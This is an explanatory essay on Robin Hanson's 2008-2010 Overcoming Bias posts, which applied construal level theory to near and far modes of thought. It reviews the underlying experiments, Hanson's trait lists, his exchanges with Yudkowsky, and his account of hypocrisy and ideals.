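# Robin Hanson's near and far modes of thinking on Overcoming Bias, 2008 to 2010

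## What did construal level theory claim when Hanson took it up?

Robin Hanson is an economist at George Mason University who, according to his biography page, *Robin D. Hanson*, has worked on prediction markets since 1988. He and Eliezer Yudkowsky were the main writers of *Overcoming Bias*, a blog on errors in human judgment, until LessWrong opened and *Overcoming Bias* became Hanson's personal blog, according to *Robin Hanson*, a LessWrong wiki entry by Vladimir_Nesov, PotatoDumplings and Pablo. Between November 2008 and 2010, Hanson used the blog to turn construal level theory, a social psychology theory about distance and abstraction, into a general account of two modes of thinking, which he called near and far.

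Two psychologists, Yaacov Trope of New York University and Nira Liberman of Tel Aviv University, first developed the theory to explain how people think about time. Their paper *Temporal Construal* (2003) dealt mainly with the near and distant future. They believed the theory extended to other kinds of distance, but had not yet worked out how. They had made that extension by November 2008, when they published "The Psychology of Transcending the Here and Now" in the journal *Science*. Hanson wrote about the article on 26 November in *Abstract/Distant Future Bias*, which Arjun Panickssery reprints in the collection *Our Thinking*, and said it had "stunning implications for our biases about the future". A blogger who heard about the article from Hanson at a prediction markets meeting in San Francisco wrote in Long Now's *Psychology of long term thinking* that it was the first serious study of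 the subject they had seen.

In his 2010 post *Near-Far Summary*, Hanson referred readers to *Construal-Level Theory of Psychological Distance*, a long review that the psychologists Trope and Liberman had just published. They wrote that "extensive research has verified" the link between distance and abstraction. Later replications, including the four tests that Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues (2025) report in *Effects of psychological distance on mental abstraction*, have put the link in doubt.

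### Distance and construal

Psychological distance is how far something seems from oneself, here and now. A thing can be distant in time, in space, in social relation or in likelihood (which the theorists call hypotheticality). A camping trip, for example, may be this weekend or a year away, at a nearby lake or across the country, one's own or a stranger's, a firm plan or an idle idea. The theorists treat these four as versions of one distance because they all start from the same point, the person thinking about the trip.

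A construal is a person's mental representation of something, such as a camping trip. A concrete construal includes particulars such as the tent, the matches, the insect repellent and the Friday traffic. An abstract construal keeps only a few general features related to the goal of the trip, such as time outdoors with friends. Trope and Liberman call these low-level and high-level construals, and they give two criteria for telling their features apart. First, changing a high-level feature changes the whole thing more. In their example, a new speaker changes a lecture more than a new room does. Second, the importance of low-level features depends on high-level ones. Someone who can't stand the other campers won't care how good the washrooms are, but who is coming still matters even if the washrooms are excellent.

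Actions divide in the same way, into why people do them and how. For example, people go camping to relax with friends, and they do it by loading the car and pitching a tent. A questionnaire used by psychologists lists everyday actions and offers both kinds of description for each, such as "securing the house" or "putting a key in the lock" for "locking a door". In a 1998 experiment that Trope and Liberman describe, people chose more "why" descriptions for actions set next year than for actions set tomorrow.

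An abstract description in this sense is selective rather than vague. Someone who thinks of the camping trip as exercise has picked one of its several meanings, and will leave out or distort details that don't fit, such as the afternoons in a folding chair. The resulting description is more orderly than the trip itself, but it also includes things that a packing list lacks, such as a judgment of the trip's worth and its similarity to other ways of keeping fit. The person's goal determines which abstraction is most prominent. Someone who wants to reach a friend sees a mobile phone as a communication device that a desktop computer could replace, while a pickpocket sees it as a small valuable object whose nearest substitute is a wallet.

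Distance concerns when, where and to whom the trip happens, and whether it happens at all, while construal concerns what the trip is. The theory's main claim is that each affects the other.

### The three hypotheses and their evidence

Liberman and Trope proposed three hypotheses in the *Science* article, in a passage Hanson quoted in his post. The first is that the distances are interrelated, so a camping trip a year away also tends to seem like one that other people will take to somewhere remote, and that may never happen. The second is that every kind of distance makes people think more abstractly, and that thinking abstractly brings distant things to mind. The third is that all four distances have similar effects on prediction, evaluation and action. If so, making the trip remote, unlikely or somebody else's should shift people's judgments in the same way as postponing it by a year.

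As evidence that the distances are interrelated, the review relies on a 2007 reaction-time experiment by Bar-Anan, Liberman, Trope and Algom. Participants saw landscape photographs with an arrow pointing to a near or a far spot. The arrow had a word on it, such as "tomorrow" or "year", "we" or "others", "sure" or "maybe". In one version of the task, participants pressed a key to show where the arrow pointed, and in another, to show which word they had read. They were faster when the word and the spot agreed in distance, although neither task gave them any reason to compare the two. Politeness, which people use to keep their distance from strangers, also increased with distance in time. People who wrote sightseeing tips for a tourist preferred politer wording if the tourist was to arrive in a year rather than the next day.

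*The effect of temporal distance on level of mental construal* (Liberman, Sagristano and Trope, 2002) reported a simpler test of the link with abstraction. In it, 84 students at New York University sorted items into groups for each of four scenarios: a camping trip, a move to a new apartment, a yard sale and a friend's first visit to New York. Each scenario came with 38 items, which for the camping trip included a tent, a snorkel, marshmallows and an ax. The students had to put each item into exactly one group. Some read that the events would happen within days, and the others read that they would happen the following year.

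The experimenters then counted the groups. Since each list had 38 items, fewer groups meant broader ones. Students with the near dates made 7.06 groups on average, with a little over five items in each, and students with the distant dates made 5.90, with a little over six (t(82) = 3.82, p < .001). This is a large effect relative to the spread among students, roughly 0.8 standard deviations if the two conditions were about equal in size. The effect was clear for the camping trip, the yard sale and the New York visit. In the moving scenario, the difference went the same way but was too small to tell from chance (p = .25).

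Liberman and colleagues also had students at Columbia University imagine a good day or a bad day, either tomorrow or a year from now, list what would happen in it and rate each event from −3 to +3. They predicted that the distant days would be more typical of their kind, because people think of a good day in the abstract as made up of good things, whereas a good day tomorrow also includes things like a bus ride. The 141 usable answers supported the prediction. Events in the distant days varied less, and the distant good days were better and the distant bad days worse than those imagined for tomorrow. The result for bad days counts against the simpler idea that people just see the distant future as rosy.

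Liberman, Trope and colleagues (2007) found evidence for the reverse influence, from abstraction to distance, in *The effect of level of construal on the temporal distance of activity*. In four studies, thinking about why one would do something, rather than how, led people to see a later time as the right one for doing it. In a more exacting experiment, Liberman and Förster trained people to attend either to large letters or to the small letters that made them up, then asked them to estimate distances. Practice with the large letters made a dental visit seem further off and a spot in the room seem further from the participant. It did not change the estimated distance between the experimenter and a desk, which is what one would expect if only distance from oneself counts.

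Trope and Liberman could point to results on prediction, evaluation and action. New York University students looked at graphs for 1999 to 2004 in which the last year always broke the trend. They were more inclined to expect a return to the trend in 2005 if they believed the figures came from the university's campus in Florence than if they believed the figures came from Manhattan. A radio with good sound and a nearly useless clock appealed more to people who imagined buying it in a year than to people who imagined buying it the next day, and the reverse was true of a radio with poor sound and a good clock. The number of hours people volunteered depended on how much they valued benevolence when the date was distant, and on how convenient the timing was when it was close.

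Trope, Liberman and their collaborators ran many of these experiments, often with students as participants. The theorists did not think the four distances were interchangeable in every respect. They noted that people tend to think better of the distant future than of the near future, but worse of outsiders than of their own group.

### Why distance should bring abstraction

The theorists' reason is that abstract features change less as a thing comes closer or moves away, so people can rely on them more from afar. A year before the camping trip, nobody knows what the weather will be, which friend will have a cold, or whether the tent will still be waterproof, but the wish for a weekend outdoors with friends will probably last. In Trope and Liberman's example, the goal of getting in touch with a friend is more stable than the plan to send an e-mail, because the internet connection may be down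 when the time comes.

Construal level theory extends the argument to the other distances. More people use communication devices than use mobile phones, so the broader category is more useful for thinking about strangers. Even recognising a chair from across a room requires disregarding its shadow and apparent size and attending to its shape and proportions.

Abstract thinking is a sensible response to missing details, but the theory also claims that people overgeneralise it. They learn to think abstractly about distant things, and do so even when they have all the details. For example, Trope and Liberman predict that students will ignore the quality of the room for a guest lecture until the lecture is close, even if they know months ahead which room it will be in and are sure it won't change. The sorting experiment fits this claim better than it fits an explanation based on ignorance, because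 both groups of students had the same 38 items in front of them.

In 2003 Trope and Liberman had only what they called "a speculative answer" to how the habit arises. Details of future events usually become available late, and people can often put off decisions until then. People therefore start with their general goals and leave the particulars for later, and they do this so often that distance alone comes to trigger abstract thinking. Hanson's first post proposed a different mechanism. He quoted a line about the brain's hierarchical organisation, in which higher points of the cortex represent more abstract aspects of a stimulus, and added that activity in one region makes activity nearby more likely. That would explain why near things call up other near things, whether or not the habit was ever useful.

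### Accuracy, effort and honesty

Hanson put the word "bias" in his title. Cognition and Culture's *The view from afar* (2008), a blog post from the week after Liberman and Trope's article was published, similarly called the effect "a remarkable kind of cognitive bias". But Liberman and Trope wrote of a human capacity for abstract processing and did not regard far thinking as inferior.

According to construal level theory, whether psychological distance improves accuracy depends on the task. One test asks people to recognise an object in a fragmented picture, where attention to detail gets in the way. People did better on practice items when they expected the real test to be further in the future, or thought it less likely to happen. Another test asks people to find the missing detail in a complete picture, such as a hand missing from a watch. People did worse on this one when they thought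 the real test was unlikely.

Trope and Liberman also did not accept that people think abstractly about distant things out of laziness. They cite an experiment in which a wildlife organisation argued for protecting either the orcas of Puget Sound or one particular orca called Simon. When the appeal was for the orcas in general, the difference between strong and weak arguments mattered more if the matter was distant, but when it was for Simon, the difference mattered more if the matter was near. Laziness should have made readers less sensitive to the quality of the argument whenever the matter was distant.

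Predictions about the future are a partial exception. Trope and Liberman expected people to make more errors about the distant future than about the near future, partly because they ordinarily know less about it and partly because an abstract construal omits the complications that would make them hesitate, so their confidence doesn't fall along with their knowledge. In one study in the 2010 review, a harder question format lowered people's confidence about a quiz on the same day, as it should, but not about a quiz two months away. Still, Trope and Liberman thought people make too little use of details when deciding about the distant future and too little use of general considerations when deciding about the near future.

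This explanation does not involve dishonesty or display. Trope and Liberman held that abstract thinking helps people plan, learn from the past, understand others and weigh alternatives, all of which a person could do without an audience. They did notice that people may not do what they plan. For example, they wrote that people may think of hiking trips as an important part of who they are and constantly plan them for the distant future, but never go. They took such plans to express people's true preferences, and found it ironic that people so rarely act on those preferences. In *Near-Far Summary*, Hanson "heartily" recommended their review and wrote that far minds are "more deluded and hypocritical".

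## What did Hanson list as near and far, and what did he conclude from it?

In his post of 26 November 2008, Hanson turned the findings in Liberman and Trope's article into two lists of traits. He claimed that the near traits all bring one another to mind, and that the far traits do too. One version of Babcock's wiki entry, *Near/Far Thinking*, paired the traits roughly as follows. Hanson quoted an experiment for each pair marked with a dagger.

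| Near | Far |
|---|---|
| Here | There |
| Now | Then |
| Me and us | Them |
| Likely, real events | Unlikely, hypothetical events |
| Events that break a trend | Events that continue a trend † |
| Local events | Worldwide events |
| Concrete, detailed, disorderly pictures | Abstract, coarse, orderly pictures † |
| Features that depend on context | Features that hold in most contexts † |
| Incidental features | Core features tied to a goal † |
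| Safe acts that are easy to carry out | Risky acts with attractive results † |
| Minor, local concerns | Central, global, symbolic concerns |
| Close people whose traits vary | Distant people whose traits stay fixed † |
| (no entry) | Confident predictions † |
| (no entry) | Very good or very bad evaluations |

For risky acts, Hanson quoted a finding that people are more willing to bet on a small chance of a large prize when the bet is further in the future. For fixed traits, he quoted a finding that people infer more about someone's personality from behaviour in a distant place than from behaviour nearby. For confidence, the evidence was that students were more confident an experiment would turn out as the theory predicted when it was scheduled for later.

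Some of the pairs without a dagger have support elsewhere. The first four are distances in the theory itself, and the last fits the good and bad days that students imagined for Liberman and colleagues. Worldwide events and symbolic concerns look like Hanson's extrapolation. The passages he quoted use "global" to mean "overall", when describing a trend or a personality trait. Hanson went on to write about globally organised groups, a different sense of the word that the experiments did not test.

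### The argument about the future

Hanson argued that thinking about the distant future brings the other far traits to mind, even though those traits mostly don't occur together in reality. He concluded that people give the future traits it need not have. They are too confident about it and rely too much on trends and theories. They expect the main events to happen far away, for example in space, and in much the same way across large regions. They imagine future people as organised, consistent and untrustworthy strangers. Because they have grand values in mind, they neglect whether their own plans are feasible.

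Hanson wrote that people therefore see history as an inevitable march toward a global conflict with an alien "them" opposed to "our core symbolic values", and overlook the possibility of "trillions of quirky future creatures" who are much like people today. These creatures would live for simple daily pleasures and mostly get along, in local cultures that are hard to predict.

The association is best supported between one kind of distance and another, a link that *The Common Currency of Psychological Distance*, a review of this research, also reports. Hanson claimed much more than this, that any two of his fourteen far traits evoke each other, which makes 91 pairs. The experiments he quoted cover a small share of those pairs, nearly all of which include a distance. They don't show, for instance, that thinking about risky acts makes people expect strangers to have fixed personalities.

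Hanson gave no evidence that far traits rarely occur together, though this is easy to see for the distances. A breakfast in the year 2200 is remote in time, but it will be as local and as detailed as this morning's. Trope and Liberman likewise wrote that something that happened long ago need not have happened far away or to a stranger. But Hanson's claim that these things mostly "cannot go together in reality" is too strong. A particular event two centuries away is usually less certain than one tomorrow, and a forecaster who lacks details has good reason to stick to broad claims. The mistake is to assume that the future lacks detail because one's picture of it does, and to expect everyone to dress alike because one can't imagine their different clothes.

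Association may show which way people err, but not how far, which is the harder problem. In Liberman and colleagues' experiment, students sorted things like tents and marshmallows, and a delay of about a year reduced the number of groups by about 16 percent. None of the experiments Hanson quoted asked people to forecast events decades ahead, so they can't show how much the association would shift such a forecast, or whether knowledge of the subject would cancel the shift. A direct test would compare old forecasts with what happened, and check whether forecasters erred more towards the far traits the further ahead they looked. Hanson's post doesn't make this comparison.

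The conflict over symbolic values is the least secure part of Hanson's conclusion. Conflict is not on his list, and he inferred it by combining distant strangers with risk-taking and central values. But Trope and Liberman had noted that people tend to think worse of outsiders and better of the distant future, so it isn't obvious that strangers in the distant future should seem like enemies. Wars with aliens and robots could also be common in people's pictures of the future simply because films about peace are dull.

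Hanson added that a biased picture of the future may still be correct, but thought the bias should "give us pause". By his account, then, the argument is a reason to be less confident in a typical picture of the future, but not to believe the opposite.

### The debate with Yudkowsky

The post was part of a debate on the blog in November and December 2008, when Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about whether an AI could improve itself so quickly that it would overtake the rest of the world. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) includes the post as a chapter. The post does not mention AI, but Yudkowsky's scenario had several far features, such as a single alien power and a general theory of how it would grow. If Hanson was right, people might find such a scenario plausible partly because its features fit together so well in the mind.

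Yudkowsky replied that Hanson was trying to "reverse stupidity". If people are biased towards a future with nine particular features, it doesn't follow that the future will have none of the nine. He thought Hanson could make only the much weaker claim that people neglect futures in which at least one of the features is different.

Hanson answered that the bias "does not seem to saturate after one invocation", meaning that people go on adding far elements to a scenario however many it already has. He acknowledged that Liberman and Trope mentioned no data that directly tested this. *The Common Currency of Psychological Distance* suggests he was at most partly right. Once something is distant, further distance seems smaller, even if the further distance is of another kind. A ninth far element may therefore have less effect than the first. Even if the bias never saturated, Yudkowsky's logical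 point would still hold, because a habit of adding elements doesn't show that all of them are false.

A week later, on 3 December, Hanson wrote about using theories in *Test Near, Apply Far*, which is also a chapter of the debate. He wrote that it is "way too easy" to generate new theories and abstractions, so people should test them nearby, where they know a lot, and rely on the ones that work there when they consider distant things. He cited no psychology experiments. His examples included prediction markets, which companies wanted to use for distant topics. He told the companies to settle any doubts about the method on topics with many similar forecasts over a short period, where they could compare it with other methods.

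Yudkowsky asked how this rule would have handled the arrival of human intelligence, using only abstractions tested before then. Hanson conceded that some possible observers "may well not have had enough" evidence to do a decent job. The concession is important because the rule helps least with events that have no close precedent, and Yudkowsky thought self-improving AI would be one.

### An example: a forecast about cryonics

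Cryonics is the practice of freezing people after death in the hope that later technology can revive them. In his Overcoming Bias post *Cryonics is Very Far*, Hanson quoted the blogger Katja Grace's list of its far traits. She wrote that cryonics offers a small chance of waking up a long time from now in a socially distant society, provided that technology and social institutions continue on their current trends. It also requires accepting the loss of "peripheral features" such as one's body. Grace added that cryonics is cold and that people associate it with rich weirdos.

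Suppose that somebody tries to forecast what revival will be like. Hanson's list implies errors like these:

| Far trait | What the forecaster assumes | What the forecaster leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| There and then | Patients wake in a strange, remote place | A clinic down the road from the storage building |
| Distant people with fixed traits | Future people all share one attitude to the frozen | Quarrels among doctors, courts and descendants |
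| Continuing trends | Medicine improves until revival is possible | A war, or a bankrupt storage company |
| Coarse pictures | Revival either works or fails | Patients who recover slowly or only in part |
| Core features | The person is a pattern in the brain | Getting used to a different body |
| Attractive but risky acts | A second life is worth a long shot | Who pays for a century of storage |
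| Symbolic concerns | Humanity defeats death | How a revived person earns a living |
| Confident, extreme judgments | Revival will certainly be wonderful, or certainly dreadful | An ordinary life with good and bad days |

The last column is the useful one for a forecaster because most of its entries could be looked into now, such as the finances of a storage company. The middle column doesn't show whether cryonics will work. For example, medicine may keep improving, in which case a forecaster who expected that out of a far habit of mind would still be right.

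### Disagreement

By January 2009, Hanson thought that construal level theory explained "most biases I know and care about". On January 14, he applied it to disagreement in a post that *Our Thinking* reprints. He argued that people see their own conclusions from nearby and explain them by arguments and evidence, but see other people's conclusions from afar and explain them by stable traits, such as interests and demographics. In his example, an educated person who values education easily dismisses an uneducated critic as disparaging what they lack, but finds it implausible that their own view mainly celebrates what they have.

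Hanson thought people make this error because they know in the abstract that their interests might bias them, and so assume they have already corrected for this, when they have hardly done so. His evidence was still the *Science* article, along with a well-known tendency to explain other people's behaviour by their character rather than their situation.

In the comments on Overcoming Bias, a reader, Hal Finney, objected that distance might explain why one's own reasons are more vivid than an opponent's, but not why people would think they had taken something into account when they hadn't. Hanson referred him to a new post, which added the mind's need to look good to others to the explanation. Another reader pointed out that the writer Michael Shermer had already described how smart people attribute their own positions to reason and other people's to emotion. Yudkowsky suggested that disagreements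 last longest when the source of a belief is hard to communicate, as an intuition is. Hanson agreed that people can't easily exchange many of the sources of their beliefs.

In 2009, Hanson had blamed disagreement on the detail with which people see their own reasons. New data led him to a different view in *Others' Views Are Detail* (29 July 2010), also in *Our Thinking*. In four studies, people gave their opinions on organ donation, euthanasia, illegal immigration and universal health care. Those who thought about the issue concretely were influenced by the views of a stranger they happened to encounter. Those who thought about it abstractly were less open to influence and kept closer to the ideological values they had reported earlier. The studies suggest that detail can also make people more responsive to others, because another person's opinion is one of the details.

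Hanson returned to the subject in *Disagreement Is Far*, a post on Overcoming Bias that quotes an account of an online experiment with Americans. Some of them gave reasons for their views on policies such as sanctions on Iran, and remained as convinced as before. Others explained step by step how the policy would produce its effects, and their views softened. Hanson took the question "why" to evoke far mode and "how" to evoke near mode. The result fits that reading, but a simpler explanation is that the people who explained a policy, who also lowered their ratings of their own understanding, may have softened their views because they discovered how little they knew.

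### Detail, love and sex

People who forecast a schedule by imagining each stage of the work tend to do worse than people who ask how long similar projects took. This is puzzling if detail is near and near thinking is more realistic, because adding detail to a plan should then make it more realistic. Hanson tried to explain this in *Beware Detached Detail*, a post on Overcoming Bias. He argued that detail helps only when it is attached to real experience and decisions, as when someone at a street corner checks whether it is safe to cross. Detached detail may be just as vivid, but it fills out a far thought without correcting it. His examples included the incense and stained glass of churches, films about fighting Nazis, and the future weddings that little girls imagine with little reference to real ones. In a comment on Overcoming Bias, he added that planning the furniture for every room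 in a mansion doesn't help much in getting the mansion.

This argument relies on examples, with no experiment to show that people mix up the two kinds of detail. Still, it limits what a forecaster can do about far bias. Someone who worries that their picture of cryonics is too abstract could invent a name for the clinic and a colour for its walls, but the forecast would be no better. Readers of another post, *Detail Is Near*, offered examples of detail that misleads other people. One commenter on Overcoming Bias advised sellers to say they can come down to $203,423 rather than $200,000, because buyers will take the round figure for a bluff.

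In the Overcoming Bias post *Sex is Near, Love is Far*, Hanson used newer experiments to extend the list. His main source was a 2009 paper. *Why love has wings and sex has not* argued that love directs people's attention to the long term and sex to the present, and predicted that thoughts of love would help with creative insight and thoughts of sex with analysis. In one of the insight puzzles, a dealer is offered a coin stamped "544 B.C." and calls the police, because nobody at the time could have known to count backwards from Christ. The analytic problems were logic questions from a graduate school admission test. Two studies supported the prediction, and Hanson listed love and creative insight as far, and sex and logical analysis as near.

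Hanson added unconventional art to the far side because people who had thought about distant events were more willing to count unusual works as art. In another experiment, people in a "distant" condition listed more means of transport, and more original ones, than other participants. These results connect each new trait with distance or with a style of thinking, but they don't show that the new traits evoke one another, for example that unconventional art makes people think of love.

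### The enlarged list of 2010

Hanson meant *Near-Far Summary*, from 2010, to bring all this together. He wrote that "all near aspects tend to bring other near aspects to mind", said the same of far aspects, and introduced a list with the words "The aspects:". The list is missing from the current copy on Overcoming Bias. Readers' comments there describe a picture with boxes of coloured words, which Hanson had already restored once after it disappeared. No archived copy has been found. One reader looked for the evidence and found experiments for many of the entries, but none for several of the puzzling ones.

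The fullest surviving version of the enlarged list is in *The Future Seems Shiny*, a post of 19 October 2010 in *Our Thinking*. Besides love and creative analogy, its far traits include happiness, high status, trust, self-control, polite speech, sight, hearing and support for underdogs. Its near traits include money, temptation, strong emotion, slang, taste, touch and obedience to authority. Experiments support a few of these classifications, such as that of polite speech, but the post gives no evidence of its own for most of them.

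Hanson used the longer list to explain what people expect the future to look like. Distant things in a landscape look blue, and blue things look cold, so people imagine a blue, cold future. They see less detail in distant things, so they imagine smooth surfaces and few kinds of food, furniture or car. They expect future groups to differ greatly from one another but each to have very similar members, like the Romulans and Klingons of *Star Trek*. They credit inventions to rare geniuses rather than to "vast armies" of people working on tedious details. As evidence, Hanson suggested an image search for "futuristic style", which turned up plenty of smooth blue objects. But illustrators copy one another, so the results may just as easily reflect a fashion in design.

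The longer list also made it harder to predict how people in far mode would treat trends. In 2008, Hanson had said that people rely too much on trends when they think about the distant future. He now added that they readily believe theories that long trends will end, for example that natural resources will soon run out and become expensive, although resource prices rarely rise. He also repeated his caveat that things in the future might really be "simple, smooth, blue, and cold", and asked readers only to consider that they might expect this because their minds were built to.

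## Why did Hanson think far thinking is idealistic and hypocritical?

By January 2009, Hanson thought that people's far thoughts might be systematically wrong because they are partly for show. In his view, people use far thoughts to present their values to others, and near thoughts to decide what to do. He gave this explanation, which had little to do with missing details, in *A Tale Of Two Tradeoffs*, the Overcoming Bias post to which he had referred Hal Finney.

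### Deciding well and looking good

Hanson started from the fact that people's thoughts affect both what they do and what others think of them. Having two separate minds, one for decisions and one for appearances, would take a lot of resources, and the second would have to convince outsiders that it was in control. He therefore expected a single mind that compromises between making good decisions and maintaining a good image. Ideally the compromise would shift with the situation, but this requires an easy way to tell which goal matters more at the moment.

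People also have to choose how much detail to think in. A short description of a room takes less work to study than a photo, and makes it easier to compare the room with others. Like Trope and Liberman, Hanson thought it sensible to save detailed thinking for near things, though his reason was that near things usually matter more.

Hanson's new step was to connect distance with image. An opinion about the distant future, or about what "we" should do about "them", has few consequences for the person who holds it, but listeners can learn a lot from it about that person's goals and loyalties. Decisions about nearby things have real consequences, and other people care less about how someone carries them out. A mind could therefore use distance as a simple cue for when to manage its image with sparse thinking and when to make decisions with detailed thinking.

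Hanson argued that if a mind cared only about decisions, its sparse estimate should equal the average of the estimates it would reach after adding detailed thought. More thought might change the estimate, but not in a predictable direction. A social mind can gain by letting its sparse estimates drift towards whatever looks good while its detailed estimates stay useful. Hanson added that people mostly don't notice the difference, since noticing it would defeat the purpose.

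Hanson gave the example of people who value particular foreign-born associates but oppose immigration. Suppose a manager has hired ten foreign engineers and is happy with eight. When she considers an eleventh, a mistake would cost her money, so she looks at the details. When immigration comes up at dinner, her opinion won't change the law, but her friends will notice whose side she is on. Hanson's argument implies that she will rely on her experience when hiring but adopt her friends' opinion of immigrants in general.

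The example is weaker than it looks because the manager chose her engineers, so she could consistently value them and expect less of immigrants she didn't choose. Friends with other politics would also reward the opposite opinion, so the argument predicts a gap between her talk and her hiring, but not its direction. Hanson's example of people who say they care about future generations but don't save money for them is better in this respect, because nearly every audience approves of that concern.

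His remaining example was people who say they want to lose weight but don't eat less. A reader objected that dieters know about this conflict and constantly discuss it, and that losing weight mostly benefits the dieter. In a later passage, quoted in Credit Writedowns' *Humans are built to be hypocritical* (2009), Hanson wrote that people manage their hypocrisy partly "by being stupid", so that they don't notice it, and partly "by being insincere", so that they care less when they do. This accounts for dieters, but it also means neither awareness nor ignorance of a contradiction can count against the theory.

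### Two systems, or one untidy mind?

Another reader doubted that people have separate systems for abstract and concrete thinking. He thought the same machinery does both, and moves from one to the other as it learns more. Hanson replied that he expected "a continuum of systems for varying levels of detail". Much of his argument still holds, because distance comes in degrees and concern for image could increase gradually with it. But he had also used the division to explain how people manage hypocrisy, which he wrote is hard because it takes two coherent sets of opinions that differ only where others can't see. Separate systems, "apparently implemented in distinct brain regions", would make this easier, whereas a continuum would help less the smoother it was.

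One reader proposed a simpler explanation, that keeping all of one's beliefs consistent is so much work that any mind would contain contradictions, whether or not it gained from them. The reader allowed that hypocrisy might have helped to keep apart systems that started out separate for other reasons. Hanson thought the inconsistencies "too strong and patterned to be all accidental", and argued that the more sophisticated people's hypocrisy seems, the less likely it is to be accidental. The reader answered that people also use computers in sophisticated ways, and nobody thinks they evolved to do that.

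The pattern is still the right thing to look at, because if contradictions are only a by-product of limited effort, people's far opinions should make them look worse than their actions do about as often as they make them look better. Hanson gave three examples but didn't count how often each happens.

The day after his post, Hanson added that if far thoughts flatter the thinker, other people should prefer to see near thoughts, which drive most daily actions. A friend who asks what time to bring the van is more likely to help with a move than one who believes in helping friends. People who want to know whether they are sincere should also look to their own near thoughts.

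But once observers do this, a mind can gain by producing near thoughts that look good and require little sacrifice. Hanson thought detached detail serves this purpose. Religious ritual, for instance, lets worshippers feel sure they would act as good Samaritans without making them much more likely to do so. He noted that people rarely watch films about helping poor neighbours, a subject too close to ordinary life to be safe.

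### The evidence on ideals

In *Far Idealism Puzzles*, Hanson defined ideals as abstract goals that people embrace in words, usually with pride. He quoted psychologists who had found that people's values show more in their judgments and behaviour when they think abstractly about what they are doing. He also mentioned that people on a fast-sinking ship looked after themselves, whereas on a slow-sinking one social ideals had more influence on who survived. A slow sinking also leaves time to organise the lifeboats, so the comparison is weak evidence about abstraction.

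An experiment he quoted in *Beware Commitment* is more direct. Participants considered programmes that they felt they should support but might not want, such as a policy on gas prices or a plan to exercise. Some read that the programme would start as soon as possible, and others that it would start in the distant future, for example in two years. Participants supported the distant programmes more. One reader pointed out a sensible reason for this in the case of gas prices, since drivers with two years' warning can buy a more efficient car.

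Hanson later found better support in three studies of how people present their goals, which he described in a 2014 post in *Our Thinking*. When people rated the importance of various goals, they appeared to care equally about themselves and others. When they described what it was like to pursue their goals, they appeared to care mainly about themselves. Participants considered the selfish version more realistic. The difference appeared in both individualist and collectivist cultures, but was larger in individualist ones. These results are close to what Hanson had claimed, although people may have rated worthy goals as important simply because they were on the list.

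*Far Idealism Puzzles* is mostly about findings that don't fit:

- People help more when they picture one person in need than when they picture a large group.
- Schools encourage far thinking, and creativity is far, yet schools reduce creativity.
- People put off answering a questionnaire less when it makes them think concretely.
- People make more indulgent choices for others than for themselves.
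- Power is far, yet lower-class people were more generous, trusting and helpful in four studies.
- People care less about anything that is far.

Some of these cases are a problem only for the simple claim that far thinking makes people idealistic. If far thoughts are for show, we would expect people to speak well of future generations but care little about them, and to answer a questionnaire sooner when it feels concrete. The single person in need is harder to explain, because helping requires sacrifice and a vivid individual should prompt near, selfish thinking. Indulgent choices for others are also hard to explain, since other people are more distant than oneself and should prompt virtue. Hanson's "simple resolution" was that near and far aren't the only influence on idealism, though he admitted this wasn't elegant. Until someone identifies the other influences, the theory can fit almost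 any result.

### Moral principles, power and double standards

In *Far is Hypocritical*, Hanson gave two reasons why far thinking might make idealists hypocritical. First, people apply moral principles more readily to distant situations, and then fail to act on them when the time comes. Someone may condemn tax evasion in another country and still pay the plumber in cash to avoid tax. Later attempts to repeat the experiments behind this claim gave conflicting results. Second, people feel less responsible for distant events, which makes it easier to hold high principles about them.

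The other way is through power. Hanson quoted six experiments in which making people think of themselves as powerful led them to think more abstractly, even when this hurt their performance. He paired this with experiments on cheating and double standards from *Power Increases Hypocrisy* (2010), by Joris Lammers, Diederik Stapel and Adam Galinsky.

In the first of these experiments, 61 Dutch students recalled a time when they had either high or low power. Half of them then rated how acceptable it is to exaggerate travel expenses. The other half rolled two ten-sided dice alone in a cubicle and reported the result, from 0 to 99, as their number of lottery tickets. Among the students who rolled dice, those who had recalled high power reported more tickets (p = .04). Among those who rated travel expenses, the high-power students were stricter, though this difference could more easily be chance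 (p = .08). Because different students did the judging and the rolling, the experiment didn't show that any individual condemned cheating and then cheated.

The other four experiments asked about an offence, committed either by the student or by somebody else. The ratings run from 1, completely unacceptable, to 9, fully acceptable:

| Offence | High power, own act | High power, another's act | Low power, own act | Low power, another's act |
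|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding when late (42 students) | 7.63 | 6.33 | 7.23 | 7.33 |
| Leaving wages off a tax return (88 students) | 7.57 | 6.63 | 6.84 | 7.70 |
| Keeping a stolen bike (42 students) | 4.43 | 2.93 | 3.16 | 4.70 |
| Keeping a stolen bike, deserved power | 6.90 | 5.09 | 4.38 | 4.69 |
| Keeping a stolen bike, undeserved power | 3.87 | 6.00 | 4.29 | 5.07 |

The last two rows come from one experiment with 105 students. Powerful students were more lenient about their own offences in every row except the last, but the groups were small, with about ten students each in the speeding experiment and the first bike experiment. Some of the statistics also don't match the sample sizes. For example, the main test for the tax question has 68 degrees of freedom, but 88 students in four groups should give 84.

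Hanson suspected that power goes with hypocrisy because both go with far thinking. The last row is a problem for this explanation, because students who recalled having power they didn't deserve judged themselves more harshly than they judged other people. Lammers and colleagues concluded that power makes people hypocritical when they feel entitled to it, but they didn't measure abstract thinking. To keep his explanation, Hanson would have to show that undeserved power prompts less far thinking than deserved power.

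Another worry is that Stapel's name is on the paper, and he invented data for many others. Willem Levelt, who chaired the investigation, wrote that it covered all 137 of Stapel's publications and found 55 fraudulent, with serious evidence of fraud in 10 more. Scientific American reported that Stapel sometimes became a co-author by producing data that exactly matched a colleague's needs. It therefore matters who collected the data for this paper.

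In October 2011, Lammers wrote on his university web page that he had gathered the data for all the articles listed there, or personally overseen its collection. He had left out one article he wasn't sure of. According to Univers' *All research done by Stapel under scrutiny* (2011), the missing joint article was a different one, about power and income. Lammers removed the statement within days. The abstract on the Association for Psychological Science's website has no retraction notice, so the paper appears to stand, though the case for its data depends largely on Lammers's word.

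### Homo hypocritus

Hanson also had a theory of how people became hypocrites. *Homo Hypocritus* begins with the puzzle of why humans evolved such big brains, since big brains use a lot of energy. Primates that live in larger groups tend to have bigger brains, which help them manage alliances. The top chimpanzee is often the one with the strongest coalition rather than the greatest physical strength. Human brains are the biggest of any primate's, and they grew most where population densities were high, so Hanson thought that social competition was the main cause of big brains in humans too.

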